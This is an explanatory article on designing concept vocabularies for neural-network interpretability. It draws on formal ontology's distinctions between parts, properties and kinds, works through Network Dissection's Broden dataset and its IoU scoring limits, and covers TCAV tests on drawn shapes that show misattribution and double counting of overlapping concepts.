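# Designing concept vocabularies for interpretability that separate parts from properties

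## What a concept label claims, and how parts, properties and kinds differ

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple computing units called neurons. Engineers choose how to train the network but not what each neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. They usually report it in ordinary words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies in which researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, line lengths or brackets in text.

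A concept vocabulary is the list of human concepts from which researchers choose labels for a network's internals. It can be long. CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling method for image networks, draws on the 20,000 most common English words, according to *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of the field by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023).

A long list of everyday words will contain words that overlap. Suppose one patch of a photograph of a black cat shows the cat's front leg. "Cat", "leg" and "black" all fit the patch, but "cat" names the whole animal, "leg" a part of it and "black" a property of it. If a neuron responds strongly to the patch, any of the three words could be its label, but each would be a quite different claim about the network. The tools for telling such claims apart come from formal ontology, the study of general relations such as those between parts and wholes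 or between objects and properties. *Basic Concepts of Formal Ontology* (Smith, 1998) traces the idea to the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

### How researchers attach a word to a network

To assign concept labels, researchers collect images or texts in which people, or another model, have marked where each concept appears. They feed these to the network and record its activations, the numbers its neurons produce in response. Then they measure how well the activations match the marks for each concept, and attach the name of the concept that matches best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) set out this routine for image networks, using Broden, an image collection in which a single pixel can carry the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

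Researchers attach concept labels to units, concept vectors and features. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a single channel. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each channel holds the output of one filter. A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in the layer. Researchers learn this direction from examples of one concept. A feature is one entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few dictionary entries at a time.

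Researchers label a unit or a feature by finding a word for something already in the network, whereas they build a concept vector by starting from the word. Lee and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to show the network examples that contain the concept, say stripes, and examples that do not, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses of the word "feature", for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and components of circuits, with dictionary entries now the dominant one.

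In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) bring 19 earlier studies into one mathematical framework, in which a unit's label should approximate the function that takes an input to the unit's activation. Under this strict standard, a researcher who labels a unit "leg" claims both that the unit is active when a leg is present and that it is inactive when there is none.

The smallest example has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds only to the three pets, so its activations form the list [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0]. Each candidate label also has a list, with a 1 for every picture that shows the concept, and a score compares the two lists. Recall is the share of activating pictures that show the concept. Precision is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit. Intersection over union is the number of pictures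 that both show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The label "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" is too narrow but has perfect precision. Of the three labels, "pet" has the highest intersection over union.

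All four of these labels name kinds of animal, though. If we add the label "leg", and legs are visible in all six pictures, the list for "leg" is identical to the list for "animal". Every score depends only on the two lists, so no score can separate these two labels, and a unit that responded to all six pictures would match both perfectly. Marking pixels instead of whole pictures helps separate them, because legs cover fewer pixels than animals. It does not help separate "leg" from "black" if the legs are the only black things in the pictures.

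### Part, property, material, kind

The leg is a part of the cat and can have parts and properties of its own. It has a paw, for example, and the paw has claws. The leg's blackness is a property (also called a "quality" in ontology), meaning a way the leg is. A property exists only in something that has it, which is called its bearer. Here the bearer is the leg or, more precisely, the fur on the leg.

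The leg's material is the tissue that makes it up. Tissue can be weighed, so it is not a property of the leg, but many ontologists hesitate to call it an ordinary part either. *DOLCE* (Borgo, Ferrario and colleagues, 2023), a general-purpose ontology inspired by language and common sense, uses a separate relation called constitution. In its example, a statue and the matter it consists of occupy the same place at the same time, but the matter existed before the statue and can survive its destruction.

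"Cat" names a kind, and the animal in the photograph is an instance of that kind. Subsumption is the "is a kind of" relation between kinds: "mammal" subsumes "cat" because every instance of cat is an instance of mammal. People easily confuse subsumption with parthood, perhaps because they draw both as trees. Engineering LibreTexts' *Part-Whole Relations*, a chapter for people who build ontologies, opens with the question of whether City is a subclass of Province or a part of it. Putting the words into "every … is a …" usually shows whether one kind subsumes the other. Every cat is a mammal, but it is absurd to say that every leg is a cat or every city is a province.

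Parthood and subsumption also support different inferences. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, point out that the presence of a head should imply the presence of a person, and that the detection of a person implies something that may be able to move. In the case of the person who can move, one individual falls under both words. In the case of the head there are two individuals, a smaller one inside a larger one, and "person" is not true of the head. (Dogs have heads too, so strictly the rule needs a human head.)

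Lee and colleagues criticize the concepts used in this research so far as "only vaguely interrelated", and they show how that can cause problems. Pictures of cars usually contain wheels, and wheels are round. A researcher who edits a network to replace "round" with "rectangular" will also disturb how it handles wheels and cars. Roundness is a property of wheels, and wheels are parts of cars, but a researcher who has only the words "round", "wheel" and "car" has no record of those relations and so can't use them to predict the side effects.

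### The rules for parts

The theory of parts and wholes is called mereology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), most versions of it accept three basic rules. With P(x, y) for "x is part of y", they are:

- Parthood is reflexive, so everything is part of itself: P(x, x).
- Parthood is antisymmetric, so no two different things are part of each other: if P(x, y) and P(y, x), then x = y.
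- Parthood is transitive, so any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing: if P(x, y) and P(y, z), then P(x, z).

The convention that everything is a part of itself is harmless, though it sounds odd to call a cat a part of itself. It works like "less than or equal to", which includes equality. The everyday sense of "part" is closer to proper part. x is a proper part of y when x is part of y and x is not y. Two things x and y overlap when they share a part, some z with P(z, x) and P(z, y). The cat's front half and its left half overlap in the front left quarter, though neither half is part of the other. A leg also overlaps its cat, because any part overlaps its whole.

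Transitivity draws the most familiar objections. People accept that a claw is part of a cat because it is part of a paw, which is part of the cat's leg. But they are reluctant to call a handle part of a house, even though the handle is part of a door and the door is part of the house. One standard reply is that they are using "part" to mean "functional part", a narrower relation that may not be transitive even if parthood in general is.

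Engineering LibreTexts handles a similar puzzle by distinguishing parthood from membership. A hand is part of a musician, and the musician may be called "part" of an orchestra, but the musician is a member of the orchestra, so the hand is not part of it. This distinction matters for any vocabulary that stores "part of" links, because a program that follows chains of them will draw absurd conclusions if the people who entered them used "part of" in several senses.

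### How a property depends on its bearer

Ontologists define inherence, the relation between a property and its bearer, as a one-sided dependence. The leg's blackness cannot exist without the leg, but the leg would still exist if its fur turned white.

Smith gives a formal version. Say that x specifically depends on y when x and y do not overlap and, necessarily, x exists only if y does. In symbols, with O for overlap, E for existence and □ for necessity:

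¬O(x, y) ∧ □(E(x) → E(y))

The dependence is one-sided when y does not depend on x in the same way. A headache depends one-sidedly on the person who has it. The north and south poles of a magnet depend on each other, so neither inheres in the other.

The overlap condition separates parts from properties. A leg overlaps its cat, so it cannot inhere in the cat, however much it depends on the cat to continue existing. For the same reason, nothing can be both a part of a thing and a property that inheres in it. Smith intends this result, since he denies that a substance is a whole made up of its properties, though other philosophers count properties as a kind of part.

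Basic Formal Ontology, another general-purpose ontology, has the same pair of terms. *Dispositions and Roles of Generically Dependent Entities* (2025) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower's mass, which depends on the tower, so the mass inheres in the tower and the tower is its bearer. According to the Industrial Ontologies Foundry's *has quality* entry, one bearer can have many properties, and they can last for different lengths of time. The cat's leg may be black, warm and bent at once, and it stays black when the cat straightens it.

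The black in these definitions is a particular, meaning it belongs to this leg and nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Dependence* gives the example of one apple's redness, which cannot "migrate" to another apple, however well their colours match. Borgo and colleagues likewise require each quality to inhere in exactly one thing. A rose and a book cover of the same shade of red have two separate qualities that occupy the same position in a space of colours.

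An entry such as "black" in a concept vocabulary covers a whole region of colour space, so it applies to many things that have little else in common, such as cats, pianos and tyres. A unit correctly labelled "black" should respond to all of them.

A part of a part is also a part of the whole, but a property of a part may not be a property of the whole. The claws on a cat's leg are the cat's claws, but a cat with a black leg can be mostly white.

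### Nested and co-located concepts

One concept is nested in another when its region or its instances lie inside the other's. In the photograph, "leg" is nested in "cat" by region, because the leg occupies part of the cat's region. "Cat" is nested in "mammal" by instances, because all cats are mammals. Two concepts are co-located when both apply to the same place, as "leg" and "black" do.

The pixels of a single picture aren't enough to distinguish parts from properties. If a cat is black all over, the pixels marked "leg" lie inside those marked "black" just as they lie inside those marked "cat", even though a leg is part of a cat and not part of black. Comparing pictures of different cats shows the difference: barring accidents, a cat's leg always lies within a cat, but it lies within a black region only if the cat has dark fur.

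A plain vocabulary, such as an alphabetical list containing "black", "cat" and "leg", does not record that legs are parts of cats, or that black is a colour a leg may have or lack. Readers supply these facts from general knowledge, but a scoring program can use them only if someone writes them down.

### Parts of things, of concepts and of representations

"Is leg a part of cat?" can be a question about the world, about concepts or about a network. In the world, a particular cat's leg is part of that cat. The question about concepts is whether the idea of a leg is an ingredient of the idea of a cat. It may not be for someone who thinks of cats as small mammals that purr. Philosophers sometimes speak of abstract things as having parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "Rationality is part of personhood" as an example, but notes that some object to this way of talking. The question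 about a network is whether the activation pattern that represents cats contains, in some measurable sense, the pattern that represents legs.

The ingredients of a concept, the parts of an object and the units of a network need not match. "Black" is an ingredient of the compound concept "black leg", but black is not a part of the leg in the way a paw is. A network might have one unit for cats and nothing for legs, even though cats have legs.

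*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) describes much the same three levels as a triangle whose corners are the network, the human interpretation of it, and reality. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains that in philosophy a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system. Such a component need not resemble what it represents. It isn't even clear how to divide a network into components, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that neurons, layers and other pieces of the architecture are not its natural divisions.

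Researchers therefore need to test whether parts in the world show up as parts of a representation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) took a set of nouns and looked up finer concepts for each in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, which supplied facts such as that a tire is part of a car. It then checked whether the network's pattern for the broader concept drew on lower-level patterns for the finer ones. A lower-level pattern counted as a child if it supplied at least 2.5% of the parent pattern's weight. An even split among the 500 patterns would have given each 0.2%.

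In both models, the true parents covered their finer concepts considerably better than random, unrelated patterns. This is decent evidence that the network reflects some of the world's structure. It is weaker evidence about parts, because the researchers pooled "part of" with "has a", "substance of" and "member of".

A pattern of activations can match a word well without representing what the word names. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three conditions for a pattern to represent something: the thing in the input must cause the pattern, the pattern must influence what the network does, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent. The labelling routine mostly addresses the first condition, and it shows only a correlation. Overlapping concepts are correlated with one another almost by construction, so a pattern may match one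 concept because a different one causes it.

### Misattribution and double counting

Misattribution is crediting a network with one concept when it responds to another that overlaps with it. For example:

A unit responds to anything black. Most of the black things in the test photographs are cats, so a researcher labels the unit "cat".

Double counting is reporting one fact about a network as two or more independent findings because several labels fit it. For example:

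> A unit responds to cats' legs, and the labels "cat" and "leg" both match its responses well. A researcher reports that the network has learned two concepts.

Real cases are seldom this clear. Bau and colleagues mention a unit in an image network that their procedure labelled "crosswalk" and a human labelled "horizontal lines". They treat the two labels as different descriptions of a visual concept. That seems generous, since the labels imply different responses to the same image. One would expect a line detector, but not a crosswalk detector, to respond to a picture of window blinds.

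Misattribution has a close cousin in concepts that merely appear together. *LLEXICORP* (2025), a method for explaining image networks to ordinary users, has separate categories for a network that picks up a concept directly and one that picks up something that often accompanies it, such as snow around a husky. Snow and husky do not overlap, and a photograph of a husky on grass pulls them apart. Overlapping concepts take more work, and how much depends on the relation between them:

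- For "cat" and "black", which are co-located, white cats and black pianos will do.
- For "cat" and "leg", an ordinary cat brings its legs along, so the researcher has to cover them up, or look at the legs of horses and tables.
- For "cat" and "mammal", no picture can show a cat that is not a mammal, and the only useful test is to try other mammals.

Using several labels is not always double counting, either. If one unit responds to black things of any kind and another responds to legs of any colour, the researcher has two findings. If a single unit responds to black legs but not to white legs or black tails, the researcher has one finding that needs both words to describe it.

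Labels can overlap harmlessly when they describe a picture. If someone tags the photograph "cat", "leg", "black" and "mammal", all four labels are true, and all four help people searching a photo library. Applying the same labels to a unit that responded to the photograph is riskier, because at most one or two of them may name what the unit was responding to.

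## Network Dissection: one pixel labelled cat, leg and black

The dataset that Bau and colleagues built for Network Dissection contains a real counterpart to the photograph of a black cat's leg. Newer tools exist, but Network Dissection is still useful for studying problems with overlapping labels because its vocabulary and scoring rule are simple, its code is public, and anyone can work out by hand what happens to a pixel with three labels.

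### What went into Broden

The dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), combines five existing image collections. ADE supplied scenes, objects and parts, while Pascal-Context added objects and Pascal-Part added parts. OpenSurfaces supplied materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplied textures such as "chequered". A program then gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

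*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives the size of each category. The last column below is a rough translation into ontological terms.

| Category | Labels | Average images per label | What the labels name |
|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 | the setting of a whole picture |
| object | 584 | 491 | mostly whole things |
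| part | 234 | 854 | parts |
| material | 32 | 1,703 | what a thing consists of |
| texture | 47 | 140 | properties of a surface |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 | properties |

Scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures, while the other labels mark individual pixels. The average colour label appears in about 70 times as many images as the average part label, which greatly affects the scores.

Broden's colour labels name properties of pixels, not of the objects pictured. In the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, a program looks up each pixel's red, green and blue values and assigns the most probable colour name. If a white cat's leg is in deep shadow, its pixels can therefore be labelled "black".

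Network Dissection merged labels from different collections when they shared a synonym, so that every label would be an English word. It ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms that seemed too general, such as "machine" for "car". Pascal-Part's single label "left front cat leg" therefore became two labels, "leg" and "cat", and the colour program added "black". The code also strips the word "person" from human body parts, so a woman's leg and a cat's leg get the same label.

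There was a good reason to merge. A unit that responds to legs of all kinds would match "left front cat leg" badly, and researchers would miss it. But merging throws away some information:

- Which leg it was. Nobody can get "left front" back from the merged labels.
- Whose leg it was. A program can often work this out, because the same pixel also carries the label "cat". If two cats are lying in a heap it can't, at least for ADE's pictures, because the code loads the kind of thing at each pixel and not the individual.
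- How the labels relate. The original label implied that the leg was part of a cat. After merging, "leg" has the category "part", but Broden does not record what legs are parts of, or whether the black belongs to the leg alone or to the whole cat.

The label counts in the table add up to 1,376, but both papers give a total of 1,197. The table probably counts some labels more than once because they belong to more than one category. The code has a function that picks a "primary category" for each label, the one in which the label has the greatest coverage, and this function would be unnecessary if every label had only one category.

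Most of the shared words are probably both objects and parts. The code reads ADE's objects and parts from a single list of names, but it adds a suffix to the names of colours and scenes to keep them separate, so the colour orange does not merge with the fruit. The same word can be both an object and a part because annotators may label a door as an object in a room and as a part of a car.

Being a part is a relation to some whole, and many things are parts in one picture and free-standing objects in another. If "door" is in both categories, a unit that responds to doors will count as an "object detector" or a "part detector" depending on which use covers more of the dataset, not on anything about the unit. Claims that a network has learned a certain number of objects and parts therefore need some caution.

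### From activations to a label

Network Dissection assigns a label to a unit, k, in seven steps:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation map, a coarse grid that shows how strongly the unit responds at each place. In AlexNet, an early image network, the grid for a unit in the last convolutional layer is only 13 by 13.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all places in all pictures, so that P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
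3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with smoothly graded values.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These pixels form the unit's mask, M_k.
5. For every concept c, compare M_k with L_c, the pixels that carry the label c. The score is intersection over union (IoU), with sums that run over many pictures: IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|.
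6. Count the unit as a detector for c if the score is above 0.04.
7. If several labels pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Network Dissection scores a whole layer by counting its "unique detectors", the different concepts among its units' top labels. Two units labelled "grass" count as one.

In an invented dataset of 180,000 pixels, a unit's mask covers 900, or 0.5%, all of them on the leg of a black cat.

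| Label | Pixels with the label | IoU | Above 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|
| leg | 3,000 | 900 / 3,000 = 0.30 | yes |
| cat | 12,000 | 900 / 12,000 = 0.075 | yes |
| black | 60,000 | 900 / 60,000 = 0.015 | no |

All three words are true of every pixel in the mask. Because the mask lies entirely inside each label's area, the union is that area, and the scores differ only because the labels differ in size. "Leg" scores highest, "cat" passes but is eliminated at the last step, and "black" fails.

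The unit is then labelled "leg". That label may be accurate if the unit would also respond to white legs and horses' legs, and the dataset happened to have few of them. If the unit responds only to black legs, the label is too broad, but the scores are the same in both cases.

A unit that responds to black, whatever the object, can fare even worse. Suppose its mask also covers 900 pixels, all black, with 300 on cats' legs, 300 on the rest of the cats, and 300 on pianos and tyres. "Black" again scores 0.015 and fails. "Leg" scores 300 / (900 + 3,000 − 300), which is 0.083, and "cat" scores 0.049. The method would wrongly report a leg detector. "Leg" passes whenever more than 150 of the 900 pixels are on legs.

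### Why large labels cannot pass

The failure of "black" in both examples follows from a general limit. Let m be the share of all pixels in the unit's mask and ℓ the share that carry the label. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. So:

IoU ≤ min(m, ℓ) / max(m, ℓ)

For a label larger than the mask, this is m/ℓ. The threshold fixes m at about 0.005, so m/ℓ exceeds 0.04 only if ℓ is below about 0.125. A label that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels therefore cannot pass, however well the unit tracks the concept. This figure is approximate because enlarging the activation maps can slightly change the mask's share. By the same reasoning, a label that covers less than about 0.02% of the pixels cannot pass.

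The limit is serious for colours. Eleven colours divide up all the pixels, so an average colour covers about 9% of them and can score at most 0.055. To score above 0.04, a unit would need about 74% of its mask on that colour. No unit can score above 0.04 for a colour that fills more than an eighth of the dataset, and black could easily be such a colour, because dark pixels are so common in photographs.

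Not every picture in Broden has labels of every category. The texture pictures, for example, have no marked legs, so including them could unfairly penalize a leg unit for responding to a leg that nobody marked. The score for each concept therefore sums only over pictures that have at least one label of the same category.

The limit for colours stays at 12.5%, because every picture has colour labels and the mask still covers about 0.5% of the relevant pixels. But if a quarter of the pictures have part labels and a unit's whole mask lies in them, the mask covers 2% of the relevant pixels and the limit for parts rises to 50%.

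The rule can also turn a failing label into a passing one. Suppose the earlier unit that responds to black things has only 150 of its 900 pixels on legs. Over the whole dataset, "leg" scores exactly 0.04 and just fails. But if 600 of the other pixels lie in pictures without part labels, they no longer count against "leg". The score rises to 150 / (300 + 3,000 − 150), or 0.048, and the unit is labelled a leg detector.

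Network Dissection can still find properties. Each of the 47 textures covers, on average, only a few percent of the texture pictures, well under the size limit. A texture such as "chequered" is as much a property as black is, so the method excludes labels because they cover too much, not because they name properties. Colour labels are also sometimes the best match for a unit, mostly in a network's early layers. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the project page of Bau and colleagues lists many objects and textures, some scenes, parts and materials, and "a color". The size limit is the same in every layer, so it does not explain why colours become rarer deeper in the network, but it probably makes the count of colour detectors too low in every layer.

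One real unit may be an example of this. Bau and colleagues list unit 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet, another image network, among their examples of airplane detectors. Its IoU is 0.144, more than three times the cut-off. But in a figure caption, they describe the same unit as active on "white ellipsoids and jets" and present it as a unit that generalizes over concepts.

Broden probably has no better label for this unit than "airplane". It has no category for shapes, and "white" may well cover too many pixels to pass the threshold. It is hard to know what the unit responds to without further tests, but "white, rounded and elongated" is at least as good a guess as "airplane". If that guess is right, the network has learned to detect properties that airplanes often have, and the label mistakes them for the object itself.

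### How much a score of 0.04 shows

The cut-off of 0.04 is very low. A mask and a label of the same size reach it when just under 8% of the mask overlaps the label. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben criticizes such low thresholds in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), where he argues that the evidence does not support the idea that networks represent human concepts in individual units.

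The threshold is more defensible than it looks, though. A mask made by stretching a 13 by 13 grid over a photograph is too coarse to trace the outline of a leg, so even a perfect leg unit would score well below 1. The best example on the project page, a train unit in the network ResNet-152, reaches only 0.293. A score of 0.04 is also far above chance. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, placed at random relative to a label, has an expected score of at most about 0.005, whatever the size of the label.

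The best evidence that the threshold is selective comes from an experiment by Bau and colleagues. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a blend of all of them. The rotation preserves the layer's information, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. If nearly anything could pass the threshold, the blends should have passed too.

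Zhou and colleagues add that changing the threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This supports their comparisons between networks, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular unit is a leg detector.

The labels are therefore better than chance, but a threshold that only rules out chance doesn't show which of several overlapping concepts a unit responds to. If a unit responds to black legs, then "leg", "cat", "paw" and "fur" may all score far above chance and pass the threshold.

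### What human raters could confirm

The researchers also asked people. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them fifteen images for each unit in AlexNet, with the patches that activated the unit most strongly highlighted. The raters said yes or no to whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from Network Dissection and others from people who had looked at the same unit earlier, and the raters did not know which were which. The comparison covers only units that had an approved human description. Zhou and colleagues break down the results by category, here for the last convolutional layer:

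| Category | Units | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| all | 194 | 91% | 71% |

Several of these groups are tiny, so the differences between most rows mean little. The 67% for colours is 8 units out of 12, and the 75% for materials is 6 out of 8. The low figure for textures is harder to dismiss. In the first layer, the approval rate was even lower, at 37% overall and 26% for textures.

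In one published disagreement, human raters described a fourth-layer unit as a "windows" detector, while Network Dissection matched it to "chequered". A window with several panes is chequered, so both words fit the patches. The unit may respond to windows but be labelled with a property that windows tend to have, which would be the airplane problem in reverse. Checking whether the unit also responds to a chequered tablecloth would be a good test.

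The counts for the six categories add up to all 194 units, which suggests that the researchers included each unit's top label even when it scored below 0.04. If so, approval might be higher for the labels that pass that threshold.

Even a high approval rate would not show which concept a unit detects. A rater who sees fifteen patches of black cats' legs should say yes to "leg", and also to "cat" or "black". Raters were asked whether a word was true of the patches, and several words can be true when concepts overlap. To choose between them, the raters would have needed patches in which the part and the colour vary separately.

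### What the top label prevents and what it hides

The top-label rule prevents one kind of double counting. In the invented example, the unit passes for both "leg" and "cat" but adds only one to the layer's total.

The released code does not always follow this rule. One script by Bau and colleagues uses only each unit's top label to draw a layer's bar chart. A sample script for comparing networks instead counts a unit in every category where its best label scores above 0.04, then adds up the category counts to get an overall number of "unique" detectors. The unit for black cats' legs is counted twice in that total, once as a part detector and once as an object detector. It is unclear which script produced the published figures.

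Counting concepts instead of units removes another kind of repetition. MIT CSAIL's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for the third convolutional layer of one network, lists nine units labelled "grass" and seven labelled "tree". The nine grass units should not be reported as nine discoveries, but they need not be doing the same thing either. They score only between 0.04 and 0.08, and two masks can both lie on grass without sharing any pixels. One unit might respond to green and another to fine vertical lines, and both would be labelled "grass".

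Neither rule prevents double counting across units. Suppose all the legs in the invented dataset belong to cats and make up a quarter of the cats' area. A unit that responds evenly all over cats will have about 225 of its 900 pixels on legs. "Cat" scores 0.075 and "leg" scores 0.061, so the label is "cat". A second unit also responds all over cats, but slightly more on the legs, with 280 pixels there. "Leg" now scores 0.077, higher than "cat", and becomes the label. The two units do almost the same thing, but the layer gets credit for two concepts, a whole and a part.

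The rule also hides what came second. An experiment on retraining gives some idea of how much this can matter. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognize objects, retrained it to recognize scenes, and compared the labels in its last convolutional layer before and after. Of 256 units, 139 kept their label and 117 changed. The researchers then looked at what the old and new concepts had in common:

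| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
|---|---|
| similar shape | 47 |
| similar texture | 31 |
| similar colour | 18 |
| similar type of object | 13 |
| no clear similarity | 8 |

For 96 of the 117 units, the label changed while a property stayed roughly the same. Unit 15 started as a detector of white dogs, was labelled "white" and "crystalline" for a while, and ended as a detector of waterfalls. The project page describes a unit of this kind as a "dog" detector that turns into a "waterfall" detector. White dogs and waterfalls are both white, though, so the unit may have responded to white, textured surfaces throughout while only the best-fitting object changed. Or training may have changed the unit's function, starting from what it already detected. Top labels alone can't distinguish these explanations.

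Some of the hidden information is easy to recover. For each unit, the code and its faster version, *NetDissect Lite*, save the best label in every category along with its score. The file for the invented unit would list "leg" at 0.30, "cat" at 0.075 and "black" at 0.015, which is enough to warn a careful reader. It would omit "paw", because "leg" scores higher in the same category. It would also omit "black leg of a cat", because the method scores one label at a time, though later researchers have scored logical combinations of Broden's labels.

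### Newer labelling tools

Later tools have much larger vocabularies but not necessarily more structure. The code for *CLIP dissect* stores its vocabulary as a plain text file with one concept per line, and comes with several lists of common words and a cleaned-up list of Broden's labels. A plain list is easy to extend, which is an advantage because Network Dissection cannot find any concept that Broden lacks, but the list leaves out even Broden's six categories.

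SemanticLens, a tool that Dreyer and colleagues presented in 2025, groups neurons under parent categories. It uses the images that activate a neuron most strongly to place the neuron in the semantic space of a model such as CLIP, which matches images with text. The grouping should help with nested kinds. If five neurons are labelled with five dog breeds, a reader who finds them together under "dog" is less likely to treat them as five unrelated discoveries.

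Parent categories are less helpful for parts and properties. "Leg" could go under "body part", as a kind of body part, or under "cat", as a part of a cat, and a bare link to a parent doesn't show which relation is meant. "Black" would presumably go under "colour", which is correct but puts a neuron for black far from the neurons for cats, even if every black thing in the test images was a cat.

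## Concept vectors for red, striped and triangle: a test with known answers

With photographs, nobody knows for certain what a network has learned to detect, so it is hard to prove that a label is wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing the pictures themselves and deciding in advance which properties go together. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested concept vectors this way. They drew coloured, patterned shapes, trained networks to recognize combinations such as "striped triangles", and checked whether TCAV, a popular method, correctly identified what mattered to the networks.

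### From example pictures to a TCAV score

TCAV stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced it to answer questions such as how much stripes matter to a network when it recognizes zebras. It works as follows:

1. In one layer's activation space, use a linear classifier to find a concept vector, v, that points from comparison pictures, usually random ones, towards pictures of striped objects.
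2. Take a picture of a zebra, x, and work out how the network's "zebra" output would change if its activations moved a tiny step along v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where a(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the function that turns them into the "zebra" output.
3. Do the same for every zebra picture. The TCAV score is the share of them for which S(x) is above zero. If 83 pictures out of 100 have a positive value, the score is 0.83.
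4. Train the vector again with fresh comparison pictures, many times over, and test whether the scores differ reliably from chance.

Kim and colleagues typically trained 500 vectors and tested whether the average score differed from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues trained 30 per concept and compared their scores with those of vectors trained to separate one random set of pictures from another.

The score uses only the sign of each derivative, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a huge one. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), this all-or-nothing count can also make scores vary a lot between runs.

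The significance test can reject a meaningless vector, but a vector that means something other than its label can easily pass. Kim and colleagues give an example of a vector with extra content. They trained it on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, apparently because the "CEO" vector also encoded suits and ties.

### Three versions of a drawn world

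The dataset of drawn shapes is called Elements. Each picture contains four objects, and the researchers can set each object's colour, shape, texture, size, brightness and position separately. The simple version has three colours (red, green and blue), four shapes (square, circle, triangle and plus) and three textures (spots, stripes and solid).

Every pair or triple of these properties is a class, such as "red circles" or "striped blue squares", for a total of 69 classes. A picture belongs to a class if at least one of its objects fits. "Red", "striped" and "triangle" are all properties that one object can have, so Elements tests co-located concepts, not parts and wholes.

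Nicolson and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset, which differ only in how red is associated with triangle. They compared the resulting concept vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

| Version | Which objects exist | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
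|---|---|---|
| E1 | every combination, equally often | no positive association |
| E2 | red objects are always triangles, but triangles can be any colour | small and positive |
| E3 | red objects are always triangles, and triangles are always red | nearly as high as between two vectors for the same concept |

Under Nicolson and colleagues' strict definition, a concept vector is "entangled" with a second concept if every picture that shows the second concept scores higher along the vector than every picture that does not. In E2 and E3, the "red" and "triangle" vectors are entangled at least in the looser sense that pictures of either concept tend to score higher than random pictures along both vectors.

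The example pictures changed along with the networks, so the differences in the table may not reflect how the three networks represent red. The examples of a concept contain only objects that have it, with other properties drawn from the combinations that the dataset allows. In E2, every example of "red" is therefore a picture of four red triangles. In E3, the examples of "triangle" are also pictures of four red triangles, so the vectors for "red" and "triangle" come from the same kind of picture and would be nearly identical even in a network that kept colour and shape perfectly separate.

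### Red scores high for striped triangles

The class "striped triangles" depends on stripes and triangles, not on colour. In E1, TCAV correctly gives only "stripes" and "triangle" high scores across several layers. In E2, it also gives "red" a high score.

Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score for "red" to the association between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. This is plausible even though the vectors' cosine similarity in E2 is small. Suppose the class output rises with triangles and does not depend on colour, and the "red" vector points slightly towards "triangle". A small step along the "red" vector then raises the output a little for nearly every picture. Because TCAV counts only whether the output rises, not by how much, "red" can score close to 1, just as "triangle" does.

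If this is what happened, it is a clear case of misattribution, because the TCAV result implies that the network uses red when it actually uses triangles. A careless reader could also count one finding twice by reporting sensitivity to red and sensitivity to triangles separately.

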